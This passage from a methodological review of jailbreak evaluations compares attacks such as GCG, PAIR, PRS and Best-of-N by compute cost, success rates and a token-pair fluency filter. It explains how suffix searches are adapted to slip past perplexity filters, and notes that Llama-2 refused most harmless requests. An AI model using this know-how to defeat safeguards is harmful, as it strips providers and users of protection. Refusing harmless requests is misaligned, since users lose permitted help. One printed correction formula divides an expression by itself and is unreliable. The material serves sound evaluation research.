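where $N$ is the number of attempts and $a$ and $b$ are constants for each model. From the first 1,000 attempts, the fitted curves predicted the rates at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text requests. They consistently predicted too little for the models that turned out to be most vulnerable.

The power law is puzzling because a single request's chance of success after $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$, so its chance of failure shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked Hughes and colleagues' data and found that each request did follow the exponential. The average over the list improves more slowly if enough requests have a tiny chance of success, and it follows a power law only if the number of such requests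 increases in a particular way as the chance approaches zero. Llama 3 8B didn't follow the power law. It had no such group of very hard requests, and every request to it succeeded within the attempts allowed.

This also explains why simple forecasts are too low. One way to predict the rate at 1,000 attempts is to make 100 attempts, calculate each request's success rate and put it into the formula. A request that fails all 100 times is then predicted never to succeed, although its real chance may be 1 in 500 per attempt. Feng and colleagues found that such forecasts were off by 12 percentage points on average. Their own method, which assumes that the chances follow a beta distribution (a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1), was off by 1.7 points.

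In their model, once the number of attempts $N$ is large, the share of requests that still fail falls in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ describes how many very hard requests there are. If $\alpha$ is 0.4, each tenfold increase in attempts reduces the failures to about 40% of their previous number. An attack that fails on half of the requests after 100 attempts would fail on 20% after 1,000 and on 8% after 10,000.

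*Escaping Alignment* (September 2026) argues that no power law with a fixed exponent holds. In its experiments on small Qwen models, the exponent grew with the number of attempts, from about 0.1 at the start to more than 2 after several hundred. Doubling the attempts removes 7% of the remaining failures when the exponent is 0.1 and three quarters when it is 2. A statistical model that lets the exponent change, fitted to 300 responses to each of 100 variations of each request, predicted the results for up to 10,000 variations better than Feng and colleagues' method. Most of these experiments added noise to the language model's numerical representation of the request instead of changing the request's letters, so the exact numbers may not apply to Best-of-N as Hughes and colleagues ran it.

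The study also found a sudden late rise towards 100%, which it attributes to the limited number of requests. Once all but the hardest request on a list have almost certainly succeeded, that one request determines the rest of the curve, and its chance of failure shrinks exponentially with further attempts. A longer list would probably include harder requests, so its curve would keep rising slowly for longer. A rate of 100% on 50 requests after a very large number of attempts, such as PRS reached on Llama-2-Chat, is therefore weak evidence of how the attack would do on harder requests not on the list.

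The number of attempts needed for every request to succeed also depends on the judge. For one of the Qwen models, the hardest of 400 requests had succeeded after roughly 100 attempts according to Granite, the lenient judge, but some had still not succeeded after 10,000 according to the HarmBench classifier.

### When a best-of-K rate is the right one

Feng and colleagues defend best-of-$K$ rates on the grounds that real attackers don't give up after one refusal. Attackers can automate thousands of attempts, so a one-shot rate makes a model look safer than it is. The cost is often low. Hughes and colleagues paid $9 to run Best-of-N on GPT-4o with 100 attempts per request, and it succeeded on half of the requests.

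This is a good argument for reporting best-of-$K$ rates, but it assumes that the attacker can tell which response is the right one. For an insulting message or a fake news story, reading the responses is enough. Someone who wants dangerous technical instructions but lacks the expertise to check them may get several convincing answers and have no way to choose between them. A company may also block an account that sends thousands of similar requests, and none of these tests simulate that.

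A best-of-$K$ success also doesn't mean that the attacker has found a reliable prompt. When Hughes and colleagues sent their successful prompts again at a temperature of 1, the prompts produced harmful responses 15% to 46% of the time, depending on the model. This unreliability is a problem for someone who wants to publish a jailbreak for others to use, though it hardly matters to someone who needs only one answer.

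Both kinds of rate are legitimate if the paper states the number of attempts and allows the same number for rival attacks and for the plain request. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting the whole curve where possible. Even with equal numbers of responses, one attack may need far more computation than another. According to Beyer and colleagues, the single response at the end of a GCG run accounts for less than 0.01% of the attack's computation.

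## Setting a common limit on fluency and computing cost

The computation an attempt takes depends on how the attack produces its prompts. An attack that puts the request into a ready-made template only runs the target model, while PAIR also runs a helper model and GCG tests a batch of suffixes at every step. GCG and PRS also have an advantage over attacks that keep the text readable because they are allowed to send meaningless strings, though a simple input filter would stop these.

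Boreiko and colleagues tested attacks under a single threat model. They rejected prompts with very unusual wording and recorded how much computation each attack used.

### What one attempt costs

The usual unit of computing effort is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. Running a language model with $N$ parameters over $L$ tokens takes about $2NL$ operations, because each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Computing gradients adds about twice that many operations. A long prompt therefore takes more computation than a short one, even if each counts as one attempt.

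Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, used this rule to work out the cost of one step of three attacks. The first is a template attack called JailBroken, which picks one of eight disguises for the request at random. The others are PAIR and a reduced version of GCG that tests 128 suffixes per step:

$$\begin{aligned}
c_{\text{template}}&=2N_TL_R+2N_JL_J\\
c_{\text{PAIR}}&=c_{\text{template}}+2N_HL_H\\
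c_{\text{GCG}}&=c_{\text{template}}+(128+3)\times 2N_TL_S
\end{aligned}$$

$N_T$, $N_J$ and $N_H$ are the sizes of the target, the judge and PAIR's helper model. The lengths are $L_R$ for the response, $L_J$ for the text the judge reads, $L_H$ for the text the helper reads and writes, and $L_S$ for the request with its suffix. The 3 in the last line accounts for the gradient and some overhead.

Suppose a target with 7 billion parameters writes 250 tokens, a judge with 8 billion parameters reads 2,000, and the request with its suffix is 100 tokens long. For PAIR, a helper with 7 billion parameters processes 1,000 tokens. In trillions of operations, one step then costs:

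| Attack | Target | Helper | Judge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 3.5 | 0 | 32 | 35.5 |
| PAIR | 3.5 | 14 | 32 | 49.5 |
| GCG, 128 suffixes | 186.9 | 0 | 32 | 218.9 |

GCG uses about six times as much compute per step as the template attack when the judge is included. But the judge accounts for nine tenths of the template attack's compute, and an attacker who reads the responses themselves doesn't need one. Without the judge, GCG uses 53 times as much compute as the template attack.

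The original GCG may test 256,000 candidates for one request. With the same model and lengths, testing them takes about 360,000 trillion operations, enough to sample about 100,000 responses from the target.

Ehghaghi and colleagues ran the three attacks for up to ten steps on 200 HarmBench requests. On Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR succeeded on 97% of the requests, the template attack on 94% and GCG on 73%. When its success rate first reached 50%, the template attack had used an average of 23 trillion operations per request, compared with 39 trillion for PAIR and 400 trillion for GCG. PAIR's final success rate was slightly higher than the template attack's, but it needed 70% more computation to reach 50%.

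This measure can also mislead. GCG needed twenty times as much compute to reach 50% success on the 7-billion version of Qwen2.5 as on the 0.5-billion version, and Ehghaghi and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models resist GCG better. But part of the rise occurs because every step on a larger model takes more compute, even if the model is no harder to break. The fall in GCG's success rate after ten steps, from 99% to 73%, is better evidence for their conclusion. On Qwen3-4B, GCG reached only 36%, so they record the compute needed to reach 50% as infinite. However, they ran only ten steps, compared with the 500 that Zou and colleagues used, and a longer search might well have reached 50%.

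### A fluency limit based on token pairs

Researchers who attack image classifiers usually limit how far the pixels may change, so that all attacks face the same limit. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolkit for testing attacks on language models, notes that text has no natural equivalent, because a realistic attacker can type almost anything. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) argues that the limit should instead be on how much computing an attack uses.

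Boreiko and colleagues add a limit on fluency. They argue that many attacks are already designed to produce fluent text and that filters rejecting high-perplexity text are an established defence, so in practice attacks have to keep perplexity low. The 2023 paper found that such filters caught all the gibberish optimizers produced. GCG's collapse against Chao and colleagues' filter is also consistent with this.

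Those filters usually compute perplexity with a language model. Boreiko and colleagues object that the scores then depend on the choice of model, and that nobody can see why a text scored high. They count pairs of neighbouring tokens instead, so anyone can trace a high score to the pairs that caused it.

The threat model also limits the attacker to a single chat message, which excludes attacks that build up over several turns. The target keeps a fixed safety system prompt, so the attacker can't remove it as Liu and colleagues did. But the attacker may use the target's weights and gradients, which GCG requires.

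The filter starts from a corpus of 1 trillion tokens. Let $C(a)$ be the number of times token $a$ occurs in it, $C(ab)$ the number of times $b$ comes directly after $a$, and $V$ the number of different tokens in the vocabulary. The estimated probability that $b$ follows $a$ is

$$P(b\mid a)=\frac{C(ab)+1}{C(a)+V}.$$

Add-one smoothing adds one to every count, so a pair that never occurs in the corpus still has a probability above zero. Without it, a single such pair would make a text's perplexity infinite, and the filter would reject every text with an original phrase. If $a$ occurs a billion times and $b$ never follows it, the pair gets a probability of about one in a billion.

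The filter then slides a window of eight tokens along the prompt. Eight tokens contain seven pairs, and the perplexity of the window is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{7}\frac{1}{P(t_{i+1}\mid t_i)}\right)^{1/7}.$$

A prompt fails if any window scores above 38,276. Without short windows, an attacker could hide a strange suffix behind a long stretch of ordinary prose, which would pull the average down. Longer prompts contain more windows, so they have more chances to fail.

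A window passes if the product of its seven pair probabilities is above roughly $10^{-32}$. For example, if six pairs have a probability of 0.001 and one has a probability of 0.000000001, the product is $10^{-27}$ and the perplexity is $10^{27/7}$, or about 7,200, so the window passes. With five pairs at 0.001 and two at 0.000000001, the product is $10^{-33}$ and the perplexity is about 51,800, so the window fails.

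Text with some very rare pairs can still pass the filter if its other pairs are common enough. For example, if four of the seven pairs each have a probability of 0.1, the other three can each have a probability of 0.000000001. The product is then $10^{-31}$ and the perplexity is about 26,800, which is low enough to pass.

Boreiko and colleagues chose this lenient threshold so that 99.9% of natural text would pass. It is higher than the threshold of about 1,000 in an earlier filter, but the two aren't directly comparable because the earlier filter used a language model's perplexity. A table of pairs uses only the previous token, so it predicts ordinary text much less well than a language model and gives the same text higher scores.

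An attacker who knows the counts can check each candidate prompt before sending it, so a search like GCG's can discard the suffixes that fail the check and continue with the rest. A low attack success rate is therefore more informative here than in Chao and colleagues' test, where GCG's search did not account for the filter.

### A curve rather than a fixed budget

Boreiko and colleagues use model sizes and token counts to estimate the total floating-point operations an attack uses, much as described above. They plot the success rate against this total, so readers can compare attacks at any given amount of computation.

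The threat model does not impose one hard budget, though, so each attack keeps its own stopping rule and some curves end much earlier than others. For example, one attack might stop at a 40% success rate after $10^{15}$ operations, while another reaches 60% after $10^{17}$. Comparing those final rates would give the second attack a hundred times as much computation. The fair comparison is at $10^{15}$ operations, where the second attack may have been at 10%. The first attack's success rate at $10^{17}$ operations is unknown.

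Ehghaghi and colleagues' comparison has a similar problem. They limit every attack to ten steps and convert the steps into computation afterwards, so GCG used far more computation than the template attack.

The count also leaves out human work done before the attack began. PRS starts from a hand-written template, and AutoDAN starts from jailbreaks that ChatGPT users wrote. The hours people spent on these prompts can't be converted into floating-point operations. Attacks that use ready-made prompts therefore appear to take less work than they would if the count included the trial and error behind those prompts.

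An estimate of how much work an attack takes today should leave out the work of developing the template, because an attacker can copy a published one, but a comparison of the efficiency of search methods should include it. Zou and colleagues' shared suffix raises the same question, because they searched for it once and could then use it on any number of requests.

An attacker can also reduce computation by searching on a smaller model. Ehghaghi and colleagues found GCG suffixes on Qwen2.5-0.5B and used them against Qwen3-8B, a model 16 times as large. The suffixes succeeded on 15% of the requests. The success rate levelled off early, so more computation on the small model would probably not have helped much.

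### Queries, tokens, time and money

The number of floating-point operations doesn't depend on the hardware, but someone attacking a commercial model pays per token, may have to wait for each reply, and risks having their account blocked after too many suspicious requests. For that attacker, the number of queries or tokens can matter more than the amount of computation.

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how many tokens and how many seconds 13 attacks used on Llama-3-8B. The token count includes tokens used by any helper models. The table shows seven of these attacks, with the success rates the paper measured on the same model. The paper lists PRS as LLM-Adaptive.

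| Attack | Tokens per request | Seconds per request | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttacker (fixed code template) | 889 | 15 | 57.5% |
| Multijail (translation) | 1,827 | 106 | 47% |
| DrAttack (splits up the request) | 13,734 | 283 | 15.5% |
| PAP (persuasion) | 13,790 | 48 | 39% |
| Best-of-N | 28,781 | 127 | 11% |
| PAIR | 74,162 | 112 | 37% |
| PRS | 444,005 | 668 | 97% |

The number of tokens an attack uses is often a poor guide to how long it takes. DrAttack and PAP use almost the same number of tokens, but DrAttack takes six times as long. PAIR uses 40 times as many tokens as Multijail and takes about the same time. Time depends on the hardware, the speed of outside services and how much of the work can run in parallel. For instance, GCG can test its candidates in parallel, but PAIR must wait for a response before writing the next prompt.

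PRS was by far the most successful attack in the table, but it also required the most computation. Dividing tokens by the success rate gives roughly 1,500 tokens per success for CodeAttacker, 200,000 for PAIR and 460,000 for PRS. An attacker who wants the most harmful answers per token would choose CodeAttacker, but would need another attack for the 42.5% of requests on which it fails. Xu and colleagues attribute the computation PRS requires to gradient-based optimization, but PRS uses random search, which needs no gradients. A more likely reason is that the model has to reprocess the long template every time the suffix changes.

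Few earlier evaluations reported the resources that attacks used. In a table by Xu and colleagues, only seven of 28 benchmarks, frameworks and surveys cover this. The true number is at least eight, because the table wrongly marks the paper by Boreiko and colleagues as not covering it. Only one of the four other toolkits that *AdversariaLLM* compares itself with tracks an attack's budget, and it records only the time for a whole run.

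*AdversariaLLM* records queries, time and floating-point operations, and it separates those used to find a prompt from those used to sample responses to it. Best-of-N uses almost no computation to find a prompt and a great deal to sample responses, while GCG does the opposite. A single total would not show which of the two suits a given attacker. If a provider blocks accounts after a few refusals, Best-of-N would probably get the attacker's account blocked, but GCG's long search would not, because it can run on the attacker's own copy of a model.

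Money is the easiest measure to understand, but it goes out of date the fastest. The $9 that Hughes and colleagues paid for Best-of-N on GPT-4o depended on OpenAI's prices at the time. Open models have no price per query, only the cost of hardware. Ehghaghi and colleagues needed half an hour to an hour on one graphics processor to run PAIR or the template attack on 200 requests, and 3 to 10 hours to run GCG.

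### Objections to the fluency limit

The filter's rejection rate varies widely by language. When Boreiko and colleagues translated requests, the filter rejected 68.7% of them in Finnish, 29.0% in German and none in Chinese. A mostly English corpus contains too few Finnish pairs, so ordinary Finnish looks like gibberish. A company with Finnish customers could not use this filter without changing it.

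Chinese text may pass the filter because of how it is tokenized rather than because it is fluent. Tokenizers designed mainly for English often break a Chinese character into several byte tokens, and only a limited number of bytes can follow any given one. Pairs of adjacent tokens would be common whatever the characters mean, so the filter might let through meaningless Chinese too.

None of this matters much for comparing attacks written in English, and researchers could rebuild the counts from text in another language. It does matter for the translation attack, because Zulu, Hmong and Scots Gaelic are scarcer online than Finnish. The filter would probably reject many prompts in those languages, even though they are ordinary sentences. If translation had a low success rate under this limit, the corpus would be the cause, so the result wouldn't be evidence against the attack.

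A second objection is that real systems may not filter by perplexity, though some developers have at least considered it. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding safety checks to language models, includes a perplexity check. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google DeepMind, tested a perplexity filter on emails with hidden instructions for the model. The filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text but poorly against one that produces readable text. According to the paper, such filters can also raise false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics, which naturally have high perplexity. Boreiko and colleagues' corpus includes code, which should reduce that problem for their filter.

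The limit can serve as a standard for comparison even if no one has deployed it. A provider could enforce it with a table of pair counts at little cost, and this threshold would inconvenience very few users who write in English. An attack that works only until a provider does this is less useful to an attacker than its success rate suggests.

That reply is weaker for open models. An attacker who has the weights that GCG needs can also run the model with no filter or system prompt, so GCG's rate without a fluency limit is the realistic one for them. Combining full access with a filter makes more sense as a cautious assumption about hosted models, following the computer security rule that a defence should hold up even if the attacker knows how it works.

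The third objection is that fluency has nothing to do with harm. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) illustrates this with three short sentences scored by GPT-2, an early language model. "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137 and "This film is bad" has 237, although their meanings are opposite. Misspelling "good" as "goodd" in the first sentence doesn't change its meaning but raises its perplexity to 1,045.

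*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested a perplexity filter on jailbreaks written as ordinary prose, such as role-play and invented scenarios. The filter flagged none of the 3,000 test records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks. This is less surprising given that the paper defined these jailbreaks as fluent text with ordinary perplexity. The corpus contained only 100 prompts, so most of the 3,000 records must be repeats of the same texts. Still, the result confirms that a perplexity filter gives no protection against someone who can write a persuasive paragraph.

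Boreiko and colleagues use the filter to block gibberish, which only some attacks rely on, and leave recognizing harm to the judge. The filter should therefore lower the success rates of attacks that use strange suffixes and leave those of readable attacks such as PAIR almost unchanged. If suffix attacks still succeed more often under the limit, their lead can't be due only to being allowed to send gibberish.

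## What five attacks achieve under the common limit

Boreiko and colleagues tested PRS, GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and BEAST on ten safety-tuned models, including Llama-2-7B-Chat and newer Llama models. They used 300 HarmBench requests, made up of the 200 standard ones and the 100 that come with a text to work from, and judged the responses with the HarmBench classifier. They ran each attack first without the fluency filter and then in a version redesigned to pass it.

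### Redesigning the attacks to pass the filter

Boreiko and colleagues adapted each attack by making its search discard every candidate prompt that fails the filter. Without this change, the filter stops GCG and PRS almost entirely. GCG succeeds on an average of 28% of the requests without the filter, about 1% with the filter, and 24% with the filter after being adapted. (The paper prints 9% for the unadapted attack's average with the filter, but its rates for the individual models average about 1%.)

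An attack can fail almost completely when it ignores the filter and recover when it takes the filter into account, because the filter excludes nearly all suffixes but still leaves more than any search could try. PRS uses suffixes of 25 tokens, and Llama-2 has a vocabulary of about 32,000. Suppose a filter allowed only one token in a thousand at each position, or 32 choices. Only one suffix in $10^{75}$ would pass, so a search that ignored the filter would practically never find one. A search that took the filter into account would still have $32^{25}$ suffixes to choose from, or about $4\times10^{37}$. The real filter is more lenient because it tolerates a few very rare token pairs in each window. Boreiko and colleagues found that effective attacks exploit this by using pairs that are missing from ordinary text or occur mainly in sources such as Reddit posts and computer code.

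This is why the earlier results against perplexity filters were falsely reassuring. Chao and colleagues' 3% for GCG behind a filter also came from unadapted suffixes, so it is comparable to the 1% here and is little evidence of how an adapted GCG would have performed. Providers can still infer from it that someone who copies a published suffix will probably fail, but an attacker who knows about the filter and has the computing power to search again may succeed.

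Defences other than filters have also looked stronger than they were. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, who redesigned attacks against 12 recent defences. By their account, the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the original reports had put the rates near zero.

Training a model to resist one attack can create the same false impression. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model called R2D2 to refuse requests with GCG suffixes, and GCG then succeeded on only about 6% of their requests. PRS with its usual template did little better, at 12%. Andriushchenko and colleagues then replaced the template with one that includes an example of compliance. The new template succeeded on 90% of their requests without search and 100% with search. They conclude that even a large collection of fixed attacks can make a model look much safer than it is.

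### Success rates with and without the filter

The table shows Boreiko and colleagues' attack success rates, averaged over the ten models. The last column shows how much each rate drops with the filter, as a share of the rate without it.

| Attack | Without the filter | Adapted to the filter | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 82% | 8% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% | 14% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% | 14% |
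| PAIR | 13% | 13% | none |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% | none |

The filter lowered the five attacks' success rates by about 3 percentage points on average. An attack that needs gibberish to work should have dropped far more, so meaningless text was not the main reason that PRS and GCG did well.

The drop was larger than average on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where PRS fell from 82% to 63% and GCG from 36% to 24%, or 57 and 36 fewer successful requests out of 300. On the other nine models, the average drop was about 6 points for PRS and 3 for GCG. A plausible reason is that few suffixes work on a well-defended model, so forbidding most of the candidates lowers the search's success rate more.

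In a few cases, the adapted attack did slightly better than the original, even though every prompt that passes the filter is also available to an attacker who faces no filter. This is possible only because the attacks explore a tiny part of the possible prompts, so discarding some candidates can lead a search to better ones by chance. Differences of a point or two between the columns therefore mean little. Even the larger drops measure only how much these particular searches lost, and a better search might have lost less.

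The limit did not lower the success rates of PAIR and BEAST, which is unsurprising because both already produce fairly ordinary text. Their rates of 13% and 10% also include requests that a model would have answered without an attack. According to Mazeika and colleagues' figures, Llama-2-7B-Chat answers 1% of these 300 requests when they are sent plainly, and Vicuna-13B answers 23%. On a model like Vicuna, an attack with a success rate in the low teens would do worse than sending the plain request.

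### What explains the gap to the original rates

Boreiko and colleagues conclude that success rates are "lower than previously presented". The filter can't be the main reason, because most of the gap is there without it. HarmBench's own results help to locate the rest, because Mazeika and colleagues tested GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN on the same requests with the same judge and no filter. They report standard and contextual requests separately, but there are twice as many standard ones, so the rate for all 300 is

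$$\frac{2\times\text{standard rate}+\text{contextual rate}}{3}.$$

For GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat, this gives $(2\times34.5+58)/3$, or about 42%. The next table compares the rates for the two token-search attacks on that model.

| Attack | Original paper | HarmBench's test, no filter | Common test, no filter | Common test, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 100% | not tested | 82% | 63% |
| GCG, one suffix per request | 56% | 42% | 36% | 24% |

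GCG's success rate was 32 points lower with the adapted attack than in the paper by Zou and colleagues. The filter accounts for 12 of those points, and another 14 had already disappeared in HarmBench's test. That test used different requests and a different judge from the original, and nobody has tested the two changes separately.

On the standard requests alone, which follow the pattern of AdvBench, GCG's success rate was 34.5%, 21.5 points below the original. GCG did better on the requests that come with a text, so those requests do not explain the drop. Either the standard requests are harder than the first 100 of AdvBench, or Zou and colleagues accepted responses as a "reasonable attempt" that the classifier would reject.

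The remaining 6 points are the difference between two tests that used the same requests and judge and had no filter. Differences in the system prompt, the number of search steps or when the attack stops could explain this gap. So could random variation in the search, since 6 points is only about 18 requests.

Zou and colleagues' more impressive result, an 84% success rate with a single shared suffix, has held up much less well. Mazeika and colleagues' version of the shared-suffix attack succeeded on about 28% of the 300 requests. Testing the original suffix on more requests would have made its success rate more precise, but showing how well the method usually works would require testing more suffixes.

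For PRS, the system prompt is an unlikely explanation, because Andriushchenko and colleagues had already used Llama-2's safety prompt when they reached 100%. They had tested only 50 requests, though, and on the 100 requests of JailbreakBench the rate was 90%. The judge may also account for much of the drop to 82%. In Boreiko and colleagues' own check, the HarmBench classifier missed 18% of real successes and accepted 4% of failures. With these error rates, a reported 82% corrects to

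$$\frac{0.82-0.04}{0.82-0.04}=100\%.$$

The exact match with the original figure is a coincidence, because these error rates are averages and may be inaccurate for a single model and attack. Still, the unfiltered 82% is consistent with the original rate being close to correct. The correction raises the filtered 63% only to about 76%, so the filter made a real difference on this model.

AutoDAN shows the largest gap. Liu and colleagues reported 61% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, or 66% with a language model as judge, while Boreiko and colleagues measured 1%. Mazeika and colleagues' rates, measured without any filter, also come to about 1% on the same requests. A crude judge probably isn't the whole explanation, since the language-model judge gave the higher rate. A likelier cause is the system prompt, which Liu and colleagues removed and Boreiko and colleagues kept, though no single experiment isolates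 its effect.

The claim of lower rates has less support for PAIR. Chao and colleagues reported 10% on Llama-2-7B-Chat in an early version of their paper and 4% in a later version that used different requests, while HarmBench's figures come to 11%. On Vicuna-13B, however, PAIR's rate fell from 88% in the original paper to 60% on the HarmBench requests, again without a filter.

BEAST's new average of 10% over ten models is close to its original 9% and 12% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The new average is far below the original 89% on Vicuna-7B, but that comparison involves a change of both model and judge.

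The averages depend heavily on which models are tested. Mazeika and colleagues ran all three of GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR on 19 models. On the 300 requests, the attacks' success rates average 71%, 68% and 59%, compared with 28%, 22% and 13% in Boreiko and colleagues' test without the filter. The requests and judge are the same, so most of the difference probably comes from the models. Many of the 19 had little safety training, and one of them, Zephyr-7B, answered 84% of the requests without an attack. Boreiko and colleagues' low averages are therefore good evidence of how these attacks do on better-defended models, but they don't show that a rate of 99% on Vicuna was wrong.

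### Stricter filters and filters that use a language model

Boreiko and colleagues also tried stricter thresholds on Llama-2-7B-Chat. When they let 95% of natural text pass instead of 99.9%, PRS succeeded on at most about 25% of the requests.

This shows that a fluency filter can be more effective than the main results suggest, but the stricter filter also rejects 50 out of every 1,000 genuine texts instead of 1. Most of the affected users would be asking for something harmless, and they would have no obvious way to tell what was wrong with their wording. The problem would be worse for people who write in other languages.

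The 25% figure is also imprecise because it comes from only the first 50 requests, with three runs of the search. Repeated runs reduce the effect of luck in the search, but they don't make the 50 requests more representative. If the 50 were a random sample, a measured rate of 25% would be compatible with a true rate between roughly 13% and 37%. An attacker with more computation might also achieve a higher rate, because a stricter threshold makes good suffixes harder to find but doesn't necessarily eliminate them.

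Boreiko and colleagues adapted PRS to two kinds of perplexity filter, one that uses a table of token pairs and one that uses a language model. PRS succeeded on 62% of the requests against each filter, but it needed about 4.5 times as many operations against the one that uses a language model ($2.34\times10^{17}$, compared with $5.17\times10^{16}$).

The attack needs more compute against the language-model filter because it has to run a language model on its candidates to find out whether they pass, while looking up pairs in a table takes almost none. Making attacks use 4.5 times as much compute is a modest advantage for a provider, which would also have to run the language model on every incoming message. For researchers who want to compare attacks, the table filter seems to give much the same results. The comparison used fewer search steps than the main experiment, however, so it doesn't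 show whether the two rates would stay equal in a longer search.

Newer papers still use model-based filters and set their own thresholds. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026), which presents an attack designed to produce coherent text, uses each target model to calculate the perplexity of the prompts it receives. The paper sets each model's threshold so that the filter would reject 10% of 5,000 genuine English chat requests. The thresholds range from 245 for Mistral-7B to 536 for Qwen2.5-7B.

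With separate thresholds, every filter rejects the same share of genuine requests, but the limit changes with the target. If an attack does better on Qwen than on Mistral, the reason could be Qwen's safety training or the way Qwen scores text. Boreiko and colleagues avoid this problem by using the same table of pairs for every target.

The attack's prompts had an average perplexity between 44 and 105 in the basic setup, depending on the model, far below all the thresholds. So an attack designed to be fluent can easily stay below the threshold, even when the filter is strict enough to reject one genuine request in ten.

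### Why searching for tokens beat writing fluently

After Boreiko and colleagues adapted the attacks to the fluency limit, PRS and GCG were the top two, as they had been without a filter. The original versions of both scored near zero behind the filter, so testing only the original versions would have favoured the attacks built to produce readable text.

The fluent attacks, PAIR and BEAST, keep to likely text, so they exclude a vast number of strange prompts that would pass the filter. The adapted token searches can use those prompts because they exclude only what the filter rejects.

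PRS and GCG also use more information about the target. GCG uses the model's gradients and PRS its token probabilities, so at each step they can measure whether a change brought the model slightly closer to complying. PAIR uses only the response and a judge's score. Against a commercial model that returns only its responses, neither GCG nor PRS could run directly, and the ranking could be quite different.

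Searching for tokens is not enough by itself, or GCG would not trail PRS by 58 points under the filter. PRS also has a carefully written template. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the parts separately on three open models:

| Model | Template alone | With random search | Also starting from earlier successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
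| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |

On the two Llama models, the template achieved nothing without the search. GCG also searches, but without such a template, and does far worse, so the combination seems to matter most. PRS is an awkward example of a token-search attack because most of its prompt is readable text written by people.

GCG's lead over AutoDAN is less secure, because it was only 5 points under the filter and depends on which models are tested. On HarmBench's standard requests, AutoDAN beat GCG on 11 of the 19 models that Mazeika and colleagues tested with both attacks. But GCG was far ahead on all three sizes of Llama-2, where AutoDAN succeeded on at most 1% of requests. A test with many models that resemble Llama-2 will therefore favour GCG.

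Ehghaghi and colleagues found the opposite order when they ran GCG and PAIR on nine models without a fluency limit. PAIR had the higher success rate on seven models and tied with GCG on the other two, where both succeeded on practically every request. On Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama-3.1, PAIR reached 79% and GCG 54% after the last stage of training.

Their reduced GCG tested only 1,280 candidates per request, half a percent of a full run. They also used a different judge, a general chat model with 8 billion parameters, and gave PAIR the judge's verdict after every attempt. PAIR could therefore adjust its prompts to the same judge that determined the final success rate.

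The two results are compatible if PAIR succeeds early or not at all, while GCG improves slowly over a long search. PAIR would then be the better choice for an attacker with little computing power or a weakly defended target, and GCG for an attacker with more time and a target like Llama-2. Nobody has tested this directly by running both attacks with full budgets on the same models and plotting their success against computation, using the same judge.

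### Newer Llama models were no safer against PRS

Boreiko and colleagues found that the newer Llama models resisted PRS no better than Llama-2. PRS succeeded on 97% of the requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a higher rate than on Llama-2-7B-Chat with or without the filter. Andriushchenko and colleagues had already found that random search worked twice as often on Llama-3-8B as on Llama-2-7B-Chat when it did not start from earlier successes.

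Llama-2's frequent refusals may be part of the explanation. It refused even most of JailbreakBench's harmless requests, and a model this quick to refuse will also stop some attacks. If Meta made the later models more likely to answer ordinary questions, those models may have lost some of that protection. Boreiko and colleagues' experiment can't confirm this, because it doesn't measure how the models respond to harmless requests.

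The result also covers only one attack, and other attacks can rank the same models differently. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version given extra safety training. The extra training lowered PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. A test using only GCG would have suggested that the safety training made the model more vulnerable.

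## Checking other settings, independent reruns and newer models

Most attacks have adjustable settings, such as the template PAIR's helper model follows or the number of rounds it gets. Researchers who try several settings tend to put the best result in the abstract. To tell whether that result overstates how well the attack works, readers need to know the success rates for the other settings, how the researchers picked the best one, and whether anyone else gets the same rate.

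### Best, average and combined rates

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested two attacks, PAIR and bijection learning, under many settings, using 100 HarmBench requests and the HarmBench classifier. For PAIR, they combined three templates with one, two or three rounds, which gives nine settings. In bijection learning, the attacker teaches the target a letter code through examples and then sends the request in that code. They varied the number of examples and the number of letters the code changes, for 36 settings.

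They propose two measures to publish alongside the best rate. The variant sensitivity measure (VSM) shows how far the best setting is from the average:

$$\text{VSM}=\frac{\text{best rate}-\text{average rate}}{\text{best rate}}.$$

It is 0 if all settings do equally well and close to 1 if only one of many works. The second measure, union coverage, is the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeds.

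| Attack and target | Settings | Best | Average | VSM | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 40% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 52% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 16% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 3% | 0.84 | 43% |

If a paper reported an 81% success rate for bijection learning on Mistral-7B, that figure would be five times the average rate but lower than what an attacker could achieve by trying all 36 settings.

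One could object that the average is irrelevant because an attacker will use the best setting. Maple and colleagues accept that the best rate is correct for what it measures, and they don't want papers to stop reporting it. Once a paper has published its best setting, anyone can easily copy it, so an average of 16% does not refute a headline rate of 81%.

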